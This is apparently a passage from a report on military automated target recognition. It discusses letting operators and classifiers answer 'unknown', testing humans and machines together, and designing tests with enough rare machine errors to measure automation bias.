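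Both the machine and the person should be able to answer "unknown". In the harder aircraft rounds, one of the three identifying features was completely hidden, so participants could not always work out the right answer, but they still had to choose "friendly" or "enemy", which a real operator shouldn't have to do. The device in Wang's experiment did report "unknown", and participants used that report better when they knew how reliable it was. This is some support for allowing "unknown", but only for a device that waits for a reply from a transponder. None of these experiments shows whether gunners use a classifier's "unknown" well. Training would at least have to make clear that "unknown" does not mean "enemy".

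Armies should test the person and the machine together, as Jatho and Kroll recommend. *Evaluating the benefits of assisted target recognition* (Eckstein and Irvine, 2001) describes a demonstration of procedures for comparing analysts' work with and without ATR. Gor and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that teamwork helped, at least in quizzes. The method is therefore well established, but a good result for one team doesn't apply to a team with a different machine. Jatho and Kroll give the example of chess, where weak players with computers once beat both grandmasters and the best programs. Programs have since become so strong that a weak player would probably make their play worse.

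Such a test must include enough machine errors to show how people respond to them. If the system is right 98% of the time, 1,000 images contain only about 20 errors, too few to measure precisely how many the gunner catches. Testers could add more errors, but that may change how the gunner behaves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A gunner who sees the machine fail every few minutes will probably watch it more closely than one who has seen 49 correct answers in a row. A realistic test therefore needs rare errors, long sessions and many gunners.
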